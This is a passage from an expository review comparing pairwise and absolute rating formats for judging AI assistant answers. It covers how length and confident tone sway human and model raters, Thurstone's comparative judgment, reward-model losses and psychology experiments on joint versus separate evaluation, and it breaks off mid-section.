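# Pairwise comparison versus absolute scoring and raters' sensitivity to presentation

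## The rating formats and what counts as being swayed by presentation

Developers of AI assistants depend on judgments of the assistants' answers to train new systems and rank finished ones. People supply many of these judgments, and language models acting as judges supply many more. A rater can say which of two answers to the same prompt is better (pairwise comparison) or give each answer its own score or verdict (absolute scoring). Under both formats, raters sometimes reward length or a confident tone instead of correctness. Researchers disagree about which format makes this worse.

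*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reprints an arithmetic question that shows the problem. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chat assistants. Some people board a bus at the terminal. At the first stop, half of them get off and 4 get on. At the second, 6 get off and 8 get on, leaving 25 people on the bus as it heads to the third. How many boarded at the terminal? The right answer is 38, but the assistant in the test set answered 15. The researchers had another model rewrite that answer in several styles without correcting it. One version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

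Suppose one answer to an arithmetic problem is a long, very confident "15" and another is a bare "38". A rater who sees both can tell that at least one is wrong, and may work out the sum. But the rater may instead find that the long answer sounds like an expert and the short one like a guess. A rater who sees only the long answer has no conflicting number to prompt a check, but also no short answer to make the long one look thorough by comparison. It is not obvious which rater will do better.

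### The formats

The simplest pairwise comparison is a forced choice, in which the rater may not declare a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, forbade ties between valid answers so that annotators would commit to a preference and look harder at small differences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, let raters answer "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". Many designs also grade the strength of the preference. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes five options that run from "much better" for one answer, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. Although these options resemble a rating scale, they record how the two answers compare, not how good either one is.

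A Likert rating is an absolute score on a short ordered scale, often 1 to 7. A 6 is better than a 5, but in the rater's mind the step between them may not equal the step from 2 to 3. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that averaging such scores assumes equal steps. Even when the steps are equal, rounding can reverse which system has the higher average. Suppose system X writes two answers worth 3.4 each, and system Y writes one worth 2.6 and one worth 3.6. X is better on average, 3.4 against 3.1. But a rater who must use whole numbers records 3 and 3 for X and 3 and 4 for Y, which gives Y the higher average, 3.5 against 3.

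A pass-fail rating is an absolute verdict with two values, such as correct and incorrect. In rubric scoring, the rater adds up points for items on a list fixed in advance. Translation researchers have developed a related method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which counts faults instead of merits. As Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, annotators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and give the error a category and a severity, which determine the penalty. A segment without errors scores 0.

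Discussions of rating formats most often leave out side-by-side scoring, in which the rater sees both answers while giving each its own score. Song and colleagues tested this with MQM, showing raters two translations of the same text and leaving the task otherwise unchanged. *AIR* (2025) uses a prompt for model judges that describes the task as comparing two responses, then requires a separate score from 0 to 9 for each.

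### One answer or two, a choice or a score

Side-by-side scoring does not fit neatly into a simple contrast between "pairwise" and "absolute", because each label covers both how many answers the rater sees and what kind of response the rater gives. Psychologists have long distinguished the two. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call the first the evaluation mode and the second the evaluation scale, a distinction they credit to Goldstein and Einhorn. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, use a similar grid to classify software interfaces.

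| | The response is a choice | The response is a score |
|---|---|---|
| **The rater sees one answer** | Accept or reject (pass-fail rating) | Likert rating, rubric scoring |
| **The rater sees two answers** | Pairwise comparison, with or without ties | Side-by-side scoring |

The top left cell is open to dispute. Ou and colleagues mark it "N/A" because they think a preference needs an alternative. Hsee and colleagues, however, describe a house-hunter who has turned down everything on the market and now accepts or rejects new listings one at a time. Each decision is a choice about a single option. A pass-fail verdict on an answer is similar enough to go in the same cell, though one could equally call it a score with two values.

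Most studies that test pairwise comparison against absolute scoring change both whether raters see the options together and whether they choose or rate. When the results differ, the design alone does not show which change was responsible. Hsee and colleagues describe an older experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White that has the same ambiguity. Participants judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour, such as $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour, or $500 each. Those who saw the two settlements together said which was more acceptable, while those who saw them one at a time rated how acceptable each was. Preferences reversed, but the cause could have been either seeing the options together or the different type of response.

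Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, removed the ambiguity by keeping the response format the same. He asked students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one in like-new condition with 10,000 entries and one with a torn cover and 20,000 entries. Some students priced both and others priced only one. Everyone answered in dollars, but the dictionary with the higher price differed between the two groups. Seeing options together can therefore change a judgment even when nobody has to choose between them.

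Separation also comes in degrees. Hsee and colleagues call an evaluation purely separate only if the rater sees one option and never sees the other. A person who scores several answers to the same prompt in turn can compare each with the ones they remember. This is common. In the translation study, for example, the same three annotators judged every system's version of a document, even in the condition that showed one translation at a time. A model judge that receives each answer in a fresh prompt is closer to purely separate evaluation because it cannot see the earlier answers.

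A single rating session can also use more than one format. Raters for *Command A* scored each answer from 1 to 5 and then stated a preference. Wang and colleagues' annotators also scored the answers before stating a preference.

### Turning scores into preferences

To compare the formats, researchers have to put the labels into a common form, usually by converting scores into preferences. Bansal and colleagues use the standard rule, in which the answer with the higher score wins (a 5 beats a 4) and equal scores make a tie.

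Converting scores into pairwise labels discards how good the two answers were and how far apart they scored. A 7 against a 1 yields the same label as a 5 against a 4, and two answers that each score 2 tie just as two that each score 6 do. The conversion also creates ties because a short scale has few scores to choose from. Wang and colleagues note that two responses may both deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable. To get finer scores from a model judge, Tripathi and colleagues average the scores from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This can separate answers that would otherwise receive the same whole-number score.

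No rule works in the other direction. Give a rater two wrong answers to the bus question, "15" and "40", and a forced choice will produce a winner. Nothing in the label tells this winner apart from a correct answer that beat a wrong one. A tie option helps only a little. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, the third button stood for "equally good/bad", so two excellent answers and two useless ones left the same record. The win rate in *Command A* counts a tie as half a win:

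$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

Two models that are always wrong, and tie every time, get 50% each by this formula. So do two models that are always right.

Some pairwise formats also let raters give an absolute verdict. The rater instructions in *Aya Model* (2024) split the tie into "Both good" and "Both bad", and Wang and colleagues added "Neither response is valid" to an otherwise forced choice. These options help only if researchers keep the answers, and Wang and colleagues excluded the "neither" labels from their data.

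### Presentation effects

The criterion is the quality that the rater has to judge, such as factual correctness. A presentation feature is a property of how an answer is put that makes no difference to the criterion. Tripathi and colleagues turn this into a compact test. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer and $p$ the criterion, and let $y_f$ be the same answer after someone has added the feature $f$. The rewriting must leave the criterion where it was. If $R$ is the rater's judgment, a presentation effect is present when

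$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad \text{although} \quad p(y) = p(y_f).$$

With a single score, a rater has been swayed if the score changes when only the presentation does, as when "15" gets a 3 but rises to a 5 once the answer is called "indisputable". A pairwise judgment needs a second answer. One option is to compare $y$ directly with its rewritten version $y_f$, in which case the correct verdict is a tie. Forced choice doesn't allow ties, so a single judgment can't show whether the rater was swayed. The rewritten version would have to win clearly more than half the time over many pairs. The other option is to compare $y$ and $y_f$ separately with the same rival answer and see whether the result changes.

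The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the rater's preference changes after the experimenter adds a presentation feature to the losing answer and asks again. In absolute scoring, it can miss real effects, because an answer whose score rises from 2 to 4 still loses to one that scored 6. It can also count flips that the feature did not cause, since raters judging close pairs sometimes change their preference even when the answers stay the same. Asking raters to judge unchanged pairs again gives a rough idea of how often this happens. *PARIKSHA* included duplicates of 10% of its pairs with the order of the answers reversed, so a changed preference on these pairs could reflect either this inconsistency or the answers' position on the screen.

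In another design, the experimenter adds the feature only to an answer that is worse by the criterion, then counts how often raters rank it above the better one. This design is closest to the bus example and to the practical worry.

Preferring a rewrite shows that a rater was swayed by presentation only if $p(y) = p(y_f)$, and a rewrite can easily break that condition. One prompt from Tripathi and colleagues asks about the weather in the Arctic and requires bullet points, more than five capitalised words, and no "yes" or "no". They present the confident rewrite as following those rules just as well as the original. Read strictly, it does not, because it calls the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart" and so uses a forbidden word. It also mentions blistering winds, which the original did not. A rater judging factual accuracy would have a new claim to check, and could score the two differently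 without bias. The condition is harder to verify when the criterion is vaguer. Bansal and colleagues told their raters to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgment, and under an instruction like that nobody can show that a longer answer differs only in length.

### Bias, noise and agreement

A presentation effect is a bias, a push in a consistent direction. Raters also make errors with no direction, and they differ in how strict they are. A simple equation keeps these apart. Write the score that rater $i$ gives to answer $j$ as

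$$s_{ij} = q_j + l_i + b f_j + e_{ij}$$

where $q_j$ is how well the answer meets the criterion, $l_i$ is the rater's leniency, $f_j$ is the amount of the presentation feature, $b$ is the weight the rater gives it, and $e_{ij}$ is random noise. If one rater judges two answers, the leniency drops out of the difference between them. The term $b(f_1 - f_2)$ stays. Comparison thus takes care of strict and lenient raters (Song and colleagues do the same for MQM scores by rescaling each annotator's marks), but it does nothing in itself about length or tone. The equation is a simplification in one respect that matters a lot: it has a single $b$, whereas the weight a rater gives to presentation may depend on the format.

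Collecting more labels reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that each pair has a fixed probability of going one way, that disagreement is noise around it, and that enough labels will reveal it. If presentation has shifted that probability, more labels give a more precise estimate of the shifted value. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the confident but wrong "15" over the plain, correct "38". A majority of three raters gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 raters about 85% of the time.

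Raters can agree closely and still be swayed by presentation. If every rater picks the longer answer, they agree perfectly, but they are all wrong whenever the longer answer is worse. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for full agreement, but they compare raters with one another, not with the correct answer. Filtering the data can also raise these statistics. In Wang and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 when they kept the three most similar labels for each task and dropped tasks where even those differed widely, and to 0.878 when they dropped tasks with an average near zero. This filtering may well have removed careless work, but it would also have removed a lone annotator who checked the arithmetic and disagreed with the others.

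### From labels to a reward model

Developers rarely have enough labels to cover everything a model might write, so they train a reward model to predict how good raters would find an answer. In the usual sequence, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), they then adjust the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The format of the labels determines how the reward model learns.

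From pairwise labels it learns through the pairwise logistic loss, also known as the Bradley-Terry loss. If $r(x, y)$ is the predicted reward, $y_c$ the answer that the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal rewards, 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it, and there is no fixed reward below which an answer counts as wrong. Bansal and colleagues drop the pairs marked "equal" before training because a model cannot learn from them with this loss.

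From scores the reward model learns through a squared error. Bansal and colleagues rescale the ratings from 1–7 to a number $a'$ between 0 and 1 and minimise, on average over all rated answers,

$$L_{\text{score}} = \big(\sigma(r(x, y)) - a'\big)^2.$$

With absolute scores, the level matters, so the model can learn that two answers are both bad. But the target also includes individual raters' leniency and the uneven steps of the scale, unless someone has corrected for them. Both the pairwise and the absolute loss depend on what raters chose or scored, not on the criterion they were meant to apply. If raters favoured answers that claim to be indisputable, a reward model can reduce either loss by favouring them too.

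## What statistics and the psychology of judgment predict

The statistical case for comparison goes back to 1927 and to Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no ruler, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that a person comparing two specimens picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. A specimen that is far better wins nearly every time. One that is only a little better sometimes loses, because the two ranges of impressions overlap. The share of wins therefore shows how far apart the specimens are:

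$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical impressions the two specimens make, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads around them, and $r$ is the correlation between the two deviations within a single judgment. $x_{12}$ is the share of wins converted to standard deviations. It is 0 for a specimen that wins half the time and about 1 for one that wins 84% of the time. The simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, sets the spreads equal and $r$ to zero, so the distance between two specimens is $1.41\,\sigma x_{12}$.

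Thurstone gave two reasons why $r$ might not be zero. A judge in a generous mood sees a little more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes $r$ positive and the comparison steadier. The leniency term in the previous section's equation represents a more lasting form of this generosity. But a very fine specimen can also make its neighbour look worse than it would alone. This contrast effect makes $r$ negative and exaggerates the difference between the specimens. Thurstone guessed that contrast is strong for simple things such as weights and shades of grey, and slight for complex ones such as handwriting. If so, it should also be slight for AI answers, but he left his guess for experiments to test.

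The law places specimens on a scale of perceived excellence, which Thurstone called "at best an artificial construct". If judges admire flourishes, a specimen with flourishes gets a higher scale value $S$. The only prejudice he worried about was the kind that divides a group of judges, because pooling their judgments assumes that their impressions follow a normal curve. A prejudice that every judge shares changes the specimen's scale value, but the impressions can still follow a normal curve.

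### A worked example

Thurstone's model makes it possible to put numbers on the choice of format. Rater $i$'s impression of answer $j$ follows the previous section's equation, with two changes:

$$u_{ij} = c_j + g_j + l_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $c_j$ is only the correctness that the rater notices, and $g_j$ is the full effect of the presentation. Leniency and noise are as before. Noticed correctness can be much smaller than actual correctness. For example, a rater who doesn't do the sum in the bus question may see almost no difference between "15" and "38".

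Take a pair in which one answer is right and the other is wrong but better presented. Let $\Delta c$ be the right answer's lead in noticed correctness and $\Delta g$ the wrong answer's lead in presentation. If all the errors are normal, a single rater who compares the two picks the right answer with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta c - \Delta g}{\sqrt{2\sigma_e^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. If two different raters score one answer each, the right answer gets the higher score with probability

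$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta c - \Delta g}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_l^2)}}\right).$$

The presentation lead appears in both numerators. The spread in leniency, $\sigma_l$, appears only in the second denominator. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a leniency standard deviation of 0.7 and a presentation lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Lead in noticed correctness | One rater compares | Different raters score |
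|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% right | 72% right |
| 0.2 | 44% right | 47% right |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real raters. Comparison does clearly better than scoring when the rater notices most of the error. When the rater notices little of it, both formats do worse than chance, and comparison does slightly worse than scoring.

Scoring does better in the second row only because it is noisier. Differences in raters' leniency move every result towards 50%, whichever answer the presentation favors. This advantage disappears with more data. Averaging 25 raters' scores for each answer lowers the 47% to 34%. Reducing the noise in comparisons also improves accuracy when the correctness that raters notice outweighs presentation, and reduces accuracy when it doesn't. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, comparison is right 98% of the time in the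 first case and 39% in the second.

In this model, comparison does better in the first row because the same person judges both answers, not because that person chooses between them. If one rater scores both answers and stays equally lenient, the leniency cancels and scoring also reaches 84%.

An analyst who sees only the choices can't separate the effect of noticed correctness from that of presentation. Case V converts the 84% into a distance of 0.7 between the answers. That is the correct figure for noticed correctness minus presentation, but the analyst can't tell from the data that it is 1.0 minus 0.3.

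### How often correctness is at stake

In the example, exactly one of the answers is right. Many pairs are different. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer is

$$2p(1-p).$$

At an error rate of 30%, exactly one answer is right in 42% of pairs, both are right in 49%, and both are wrong in 9%. At an error rate of 10%, exactly one is right in only 18% of pairs, and both are right in 81%. The share of pairs with exactly one right answer never exceeds one half, and below an error rate of 50% it shrinks as assistants improve.

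Assuming independence overstates the share of informative pairs, because both answers to a hard question tend to be wrong. If half the questions are hard, with an error rate of 50%, and half are easy, with an error rate of 10%, the overall error rate is still 30%, but the share of informative pairs drops from 42% to 34%. In general, the share falls by twice the variance of the error rate across questions.

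In the other pairs, where the answers are equally correct, a forced choice can reflect only other qualities. Some of these may be real merits, such as a clearer explanation, and others are presentation. With the worked example's numbers, the better-presented answer wins 66% of comparisons and gets the higher score 60% of the time. A rater who gives pass-fail verdicts can mark both answers correct, which produces no preference, but the pairwise loss treats a forced choice between them like any other.

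This calculation fits questions with a single checkable answer. Long answers contain many claims, so two of them will seldom be exactly equal in accuracy. But the differences may be small and hard to find, in which case the second row of the table applies again.

### Noise in comparisons and in scores

According to an old argument, comparison can never beat scoring, because scores can be put in order and so must contain at least as much information as the order does. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to enter a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph, or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. The researchers then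 converted the numbers into an order and counted the errors, with a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
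| Relevance of image results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparison was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task, but the gain in accuracy varied a lot. When people estimated the distances between pairs of cities, their estimates ranked those distances hardly better than chance, while people who compared the distances directly were wrong only 17% of the time. For taglines, the two formats had almost the same error. Taglines and image results have no true answer, so "error" in those tasks means disagreement between participants, which a shared bias could lower.

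The design also rules out leniency as an explanation for most of the gain. Shah and colleagues converted scores into comparisons using one participant's answers to consecutive questions, so a habit of guessing high would largely cancel out. The worked example predicts equal error rates in that situation, but they differed. The researchers conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting.

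A comparison still yields only one bit, while a score can take many values. Shah and colleagues therefore also asked which format gives the better final estimates when someone combines many judgments. They assumed Thurstone's Case V for comparisons, normal errors for scores, a large number of judgments $n$ spread evenly over $d$ items, and qualities no further than $B$ from zero. Their measure was the minimax risk, the squared error of the best possible estimator on the set of qualities that is hardest for it. Per item, it is $d\sigma_c^2/n$ for scores with noise $\sigma_c$. For comparisons with noise $\sigma_o$ it lies between two bounds:

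$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{risk} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\!\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right).$$

Both formats have the same factor $d/n$, so a larger budget or a longer list of items doesn't favour either one. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the choice between them depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the qualities.

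The theorem gives no usable threshold, however. Since $\kappa$ is at most one quarter, the upper bound guarantees a win for comparison only when $\sigma_c^2$ is more than 80 times $\sigma_o^2$, or a standard deviation about nine times as large. Shah and colleagues say that the bounds are loose when qualities lie far apart relative to the noise. One item then beats another almost every time, which makes it hard to tell a large gap from an enormous one. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and choosing comparison if its noise is low enough. When they fitted the models to their own data, comparisons gave better estimates in the tasks where comparison noise was low.

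None of this work includes a term for the effect of presentation. Its errors average out to zero, and stimuli such as circles have no confident tone that could influence raters. The experiments are good evidence that comparison gives a more precise measure of whatever raters respond to. Whether the extra precision brings the labels closer to the truth depends on what raters are responding to, as the two rows of the worked example show.

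### Merits that are hard to judge alone

The worked example gives presentation the same weight in both formats. This may not hold in practice, because psychological experiments show that seeing a second option can change how much weight people give each attribute.

In the dictionary experiment, Hsee's students offered more for the torn but larger dictionary when they saw both, and more for the like-new one when they saw only one. He explains this with the evaluability hypothesis. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know without any comparison that a torn cover is bad. They therefore price a dictionary seen alone mostly by its cover. When they see two, they can compare the numbers of entries, so size affects the price too. The overall reversal was statistically strong among the 116 students, but the evidence that they offered more for the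 like-new dictionary in separate viewing was weaker, with a p-value of 0.1.

In an experiment reported by Hsee and colleagues, students set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a little-known language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the more experienced one $26,800 or the one with better grades $32,700. The participants attended the university that had awarded the grades, and they said afterwards that they had a clear idea of what the grades meant but little idea of what 10 or 70 programs meant.

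The most useful experiment for choosing a rating format used two CD changers, one that held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and one that held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All 202 students learned that lower distortion means better sound. Half of them also read that distortion in most CD changers ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
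|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Seeing the options together reversed their order only when people weren't given the range. When they were given it, seeing the options together didn't change the order and barely changed the prices, so one sentence of background had much the same effect as a second option.

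Hsee and colleagues extended this idea in a study of 294 students, who rated a college applicant based on a score from an invented exam. When the students knew nothing about the exam's scores, an applicant with 1,100 points got an average rating of 5.13 out of 10 and one with 1,400 points got 5.84. When they knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the same two applicants got 3.04 and 8.30. Students who knew only the average score, 1,250, rated applicants above it higher than those below it but hardly distinguished between applicants on the same side. Ratings of a single applicant can therefore reflect differences in merit strongly or hardly at all, depending on what the rater knows.

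In these experiments, the attribute that most influences judgments of an option seen alone need not be the important one. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw the sets side by side. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated his experiments in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* and called the outcome a "mostly successful close replication".

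For a rater who doesn't know the subject, the correctness of a single answer is hard to judge, like the distortion figure, while a fluent, assured style is easy to judge, like the torn or intact cover. This suggests that a rater who sees one answer will rely on style, and that a second answer can help. In the bus question, for example, a rater who sees both answers can compare "15" with "38".

But the analogy is imperfect, because Hsee and colleagues assume that people know which direction of an attribute is better, as the students knew that more entries and less distortion are good. Seeing two contradictory answers does not show the rater which one is correct, so the rater still has to do the sum. The theory fits length better than correctness. A rater who sees only a 300-word answer may not know whether that is long for the question, but can easily see that it is longer than a 150-word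 answer beside it. If the rater believes that longer answers are more thorough, the evaluability hypothesis implies that the rater will give length more weight when comparing answers than when scoring one alone.

A confident tone probably works differently, because raters can notice a word like "indisputable" without seeing a second answer. Pairwise comparison should therefore add less to the effect of tone than to the effect of length, and it might even strengthen one effect while weakening the other.

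### Differences that comparison enlarges

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, studied the downside of making differences visible. They asked 249 students to imagine that they had published a book of their own poems and to rate, from 1 to 9, how happy they would be if it had sold a certain number of copies. Some students rated four sales figures together, while others saw and rated only one.

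| Copies sold | Rated together | Rated alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw one figure gave different ratings to no sales and some sales, but their ratings hardly varied with the number of copies sold. Students who saw all four figures placed large gaps between 80, 160 and 240. Hsee and Zhang call the difference between no sales and some sales qualitative, because the values lie on opposite sides of a reference point, and the differences between 80, 160 and 240 merely quantitative. Comparison inflates quantitative differences but not qualitative ones. Here it even shrank the qualitative difference, since the step from 0 to 80 copies was worth about 5 points to students who saw one figure and less than 2 to those who saw all four.

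This inflation can change what people choose. In another experiment, some students in China chose between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one, and 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students were given one of these options without knowing of the other. Among them, the size of the chocolate made no measurable difference, and those who recalled a success were much happier, at 2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4.

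*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) reports online replications of two of the experiments, with 824 participants in total. The poetry result was replicated. The other experiment, in which people dealt with lists of pleasant or unpleasant words, did not consistently reproduce the overestimate. The effect therefore looks real in at least one hypothetical scenario but less certain when participants carry out a task.

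Hsee and Zhang call the inflated response a bias because it mispredicts how people will feel later, when they have only one option in front of them. That standard fits some uses of AI answers, because a user normally reads one answer and may not care about a small edge in layout that would decide a comparison. It is a poor standard for judging correctness, since a wrong dose in a medical answer does the same harm whether or not anyone notices it. A comparison that exposes the error improves the judgment, even if someone reading that answer alone would have cared little. The mechanism behind the bias still applies to ratings of correctness, because comparison makes quantitative differences stand out, such as a gap of 100 words between two answers.

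By contrast, a difference in correctness is qualitative to a rater who can recognise it. Hsee and Zhang repeated the poetry experiment with a professor's grades, from A to D, instead of sales figures. Students know what a grade means, and the two formats gave nearly identical curves. Similarly, a rater who can tell whether a single answer is correct should gain little from seeing a second one, but seeing both still lets the rater compare their lengths.

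### Choosing between answers and scoring them

The experiments so far changed how many options people saw. The type of response can also change the weight people give each attribute, even when both options are in view. The best-known example is the prominence effect, reported by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, online reprint 2012). People favour the option that is superior on the more important attribute more often when they choose between two options than when they do a matching task. In a matching task, people get two options with one value missing and fill it in so that the options become equally attractive. For example, they might see the price of one camera and name the price at which a better camera would be an equally good buy.

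Matching is rare in the rating of AI answers, but *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) extended the result to other types of response. Participants judged pairs of options with two attributes, such as price and quality. When they chose between the options or judged how strongly they preferred one, they favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute. They favoured it less when they used rating scales, and least when they matched options or gave money values. This suggests that a five-step preference from "much better" to "much worse" should behave like a choice, and that side-by-side scoring should give the main attribute somewhat less weight.

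If the instructions name correctness as the criterion and the rater accepts that, choosing should give correctness more weight than scoring does. But *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* defines the prominent attribute as the "most important or salient" one, and the most important attribute is not always the most salient. The two can easily coincide for a camera whose description lists its quality. They may not for an AI answer, since correctness is important but often hidden, while length is salient. The same paper proposes that the prominent attribute gains weight when the task is to tell options apart rather than make them equal, and a forced choice is a task of that kind. Wang and colleagues forbade ties so that annotators would look harder at small differences, which assumes that those differences are relevant.

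Hsee and Zhang report the same split between responses. Most people said they would choose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, but most said they would enjoy the small one more. Hsee and Zhang attribute this to a tendency to give extra weight to attributes that look objective, such as quantity. If raters share this tendency, a longer answer has an advantage whenever they must make a choice they could defend.

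How people read two options may also matter. Hsee and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Russo, Dosher and Tversky, describe joint evaluation as a comparison attribute by attribute. Hsee's earlier paper puts the contrast in terms of two models. A person who sees one option adds up the values of its attributes. A person who sees two takes the difference on each attribute and then adds up the differences. In symbols, with $v_k$ for the value of attribute $k$:

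$$V(A) = \sum_k v_k(a_k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(A,B) = \sum_k \phi_k\big(v_k(a_k) - v_k(b_k)\big).$$

If each $\phi_k$ leaves the difference unchanged, $D(A,B)$ equals $V(A) - V(B)$ and the formats agree. They can disagree if the rater magnifies some differences and ignores others.

When two answers share a mistake, such as giving 15 for the bus question, they don't differ in correctness, so the other attributes decide the comparison. A rater scoring one answer by itself might miss the mistake too, but in a comparison, the agreement between the answers gives the rater less reason to look for it. Comparing answers attribute by attribute should work best when they have obvious counterparts, such as two final figures or two lengths. Two different arguments for the same conclusion are harder to line up, so a rater may rely on a general impression of each instead.

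### What decides between the predictions

Seeing two answers together can thus help raters notice a difference in correctness, or it can make presentation influence them more. To estimate the size of each effect, we can return to the worked example, with the same noise and leniency. Suppose that a rater who sees one answer at a time notices a correctness lead of 0.2, but that a contradiction between the answers prompts a rater who sees both to check, which raises the lead to 1.0. Separate scores then favour the right answer 47% of the time, and comparison favours it 84% of the time. Now suppose instead that the noticed correctness lead is 1.0 in both formats, but that seeing the answers side by side raises the presentation lead from 0.3 to 0.9. Comparison then favours the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 72% for separate scores.

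Comparison removes differences in leniency between raters, so it can tolerate some increase in the effect of presentation and still be the better format. In the second case, the presentation lead could grow from 0.3 to about 0.59 before comparison lost its advantage. This margin exists only if different raters score the two answers. If one rater scores both answers separately and with the same leniency, any increase in the effect of presentation makes comparison the worse format.

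Which change is larger depends mainly on whether a rater can judge correctness from one answer. A rater who has a correct reference answer, or knows the subject well enough, is like the students who knew the range of distortion figures. A second answer adds little information about correctness for that rater, so absolute scoring loses little. A second answer can help other raters more, but only if the two answers disagree on a point that the rater can check and does check. Arithmetic answers offer such points, but advice on a legal strategy or a summary of a long document may not. When there is no such point, the rater cannot determine which answer is better in substance but can still see which is longer.

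The effort raters make also matters. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, participants took less time to compare items than to score them, sometimes less than a third as long. A quick look is enough to judge the area of a circle, but a rater who rushes the comparison on the bus question may never work out that 38 people boarded, and so may miss the error in "15" that the contradiction could have revealed.

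## How presentation sways absolute ratings by people

The evaluability hypothesis suggests that presentation can sway absolute scores even when raters see one answer at a time and can't compare it with a longer or more confident one. Several experiments with people point the same way, whether the raters gave scores, probabilities or verdicts of right and wrong. The experiments in this section had no pairwise arm, so they can show that presentation affects absolute ratings, but not whether it would have affected comparisons more.

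### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of AI answers and measured what raters then missed. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. A system prompt hidden from the raters set the tone. One prompt told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. A third asked for short, simple words, and a fourth for long, technical ones. The baseline had no such instruction.

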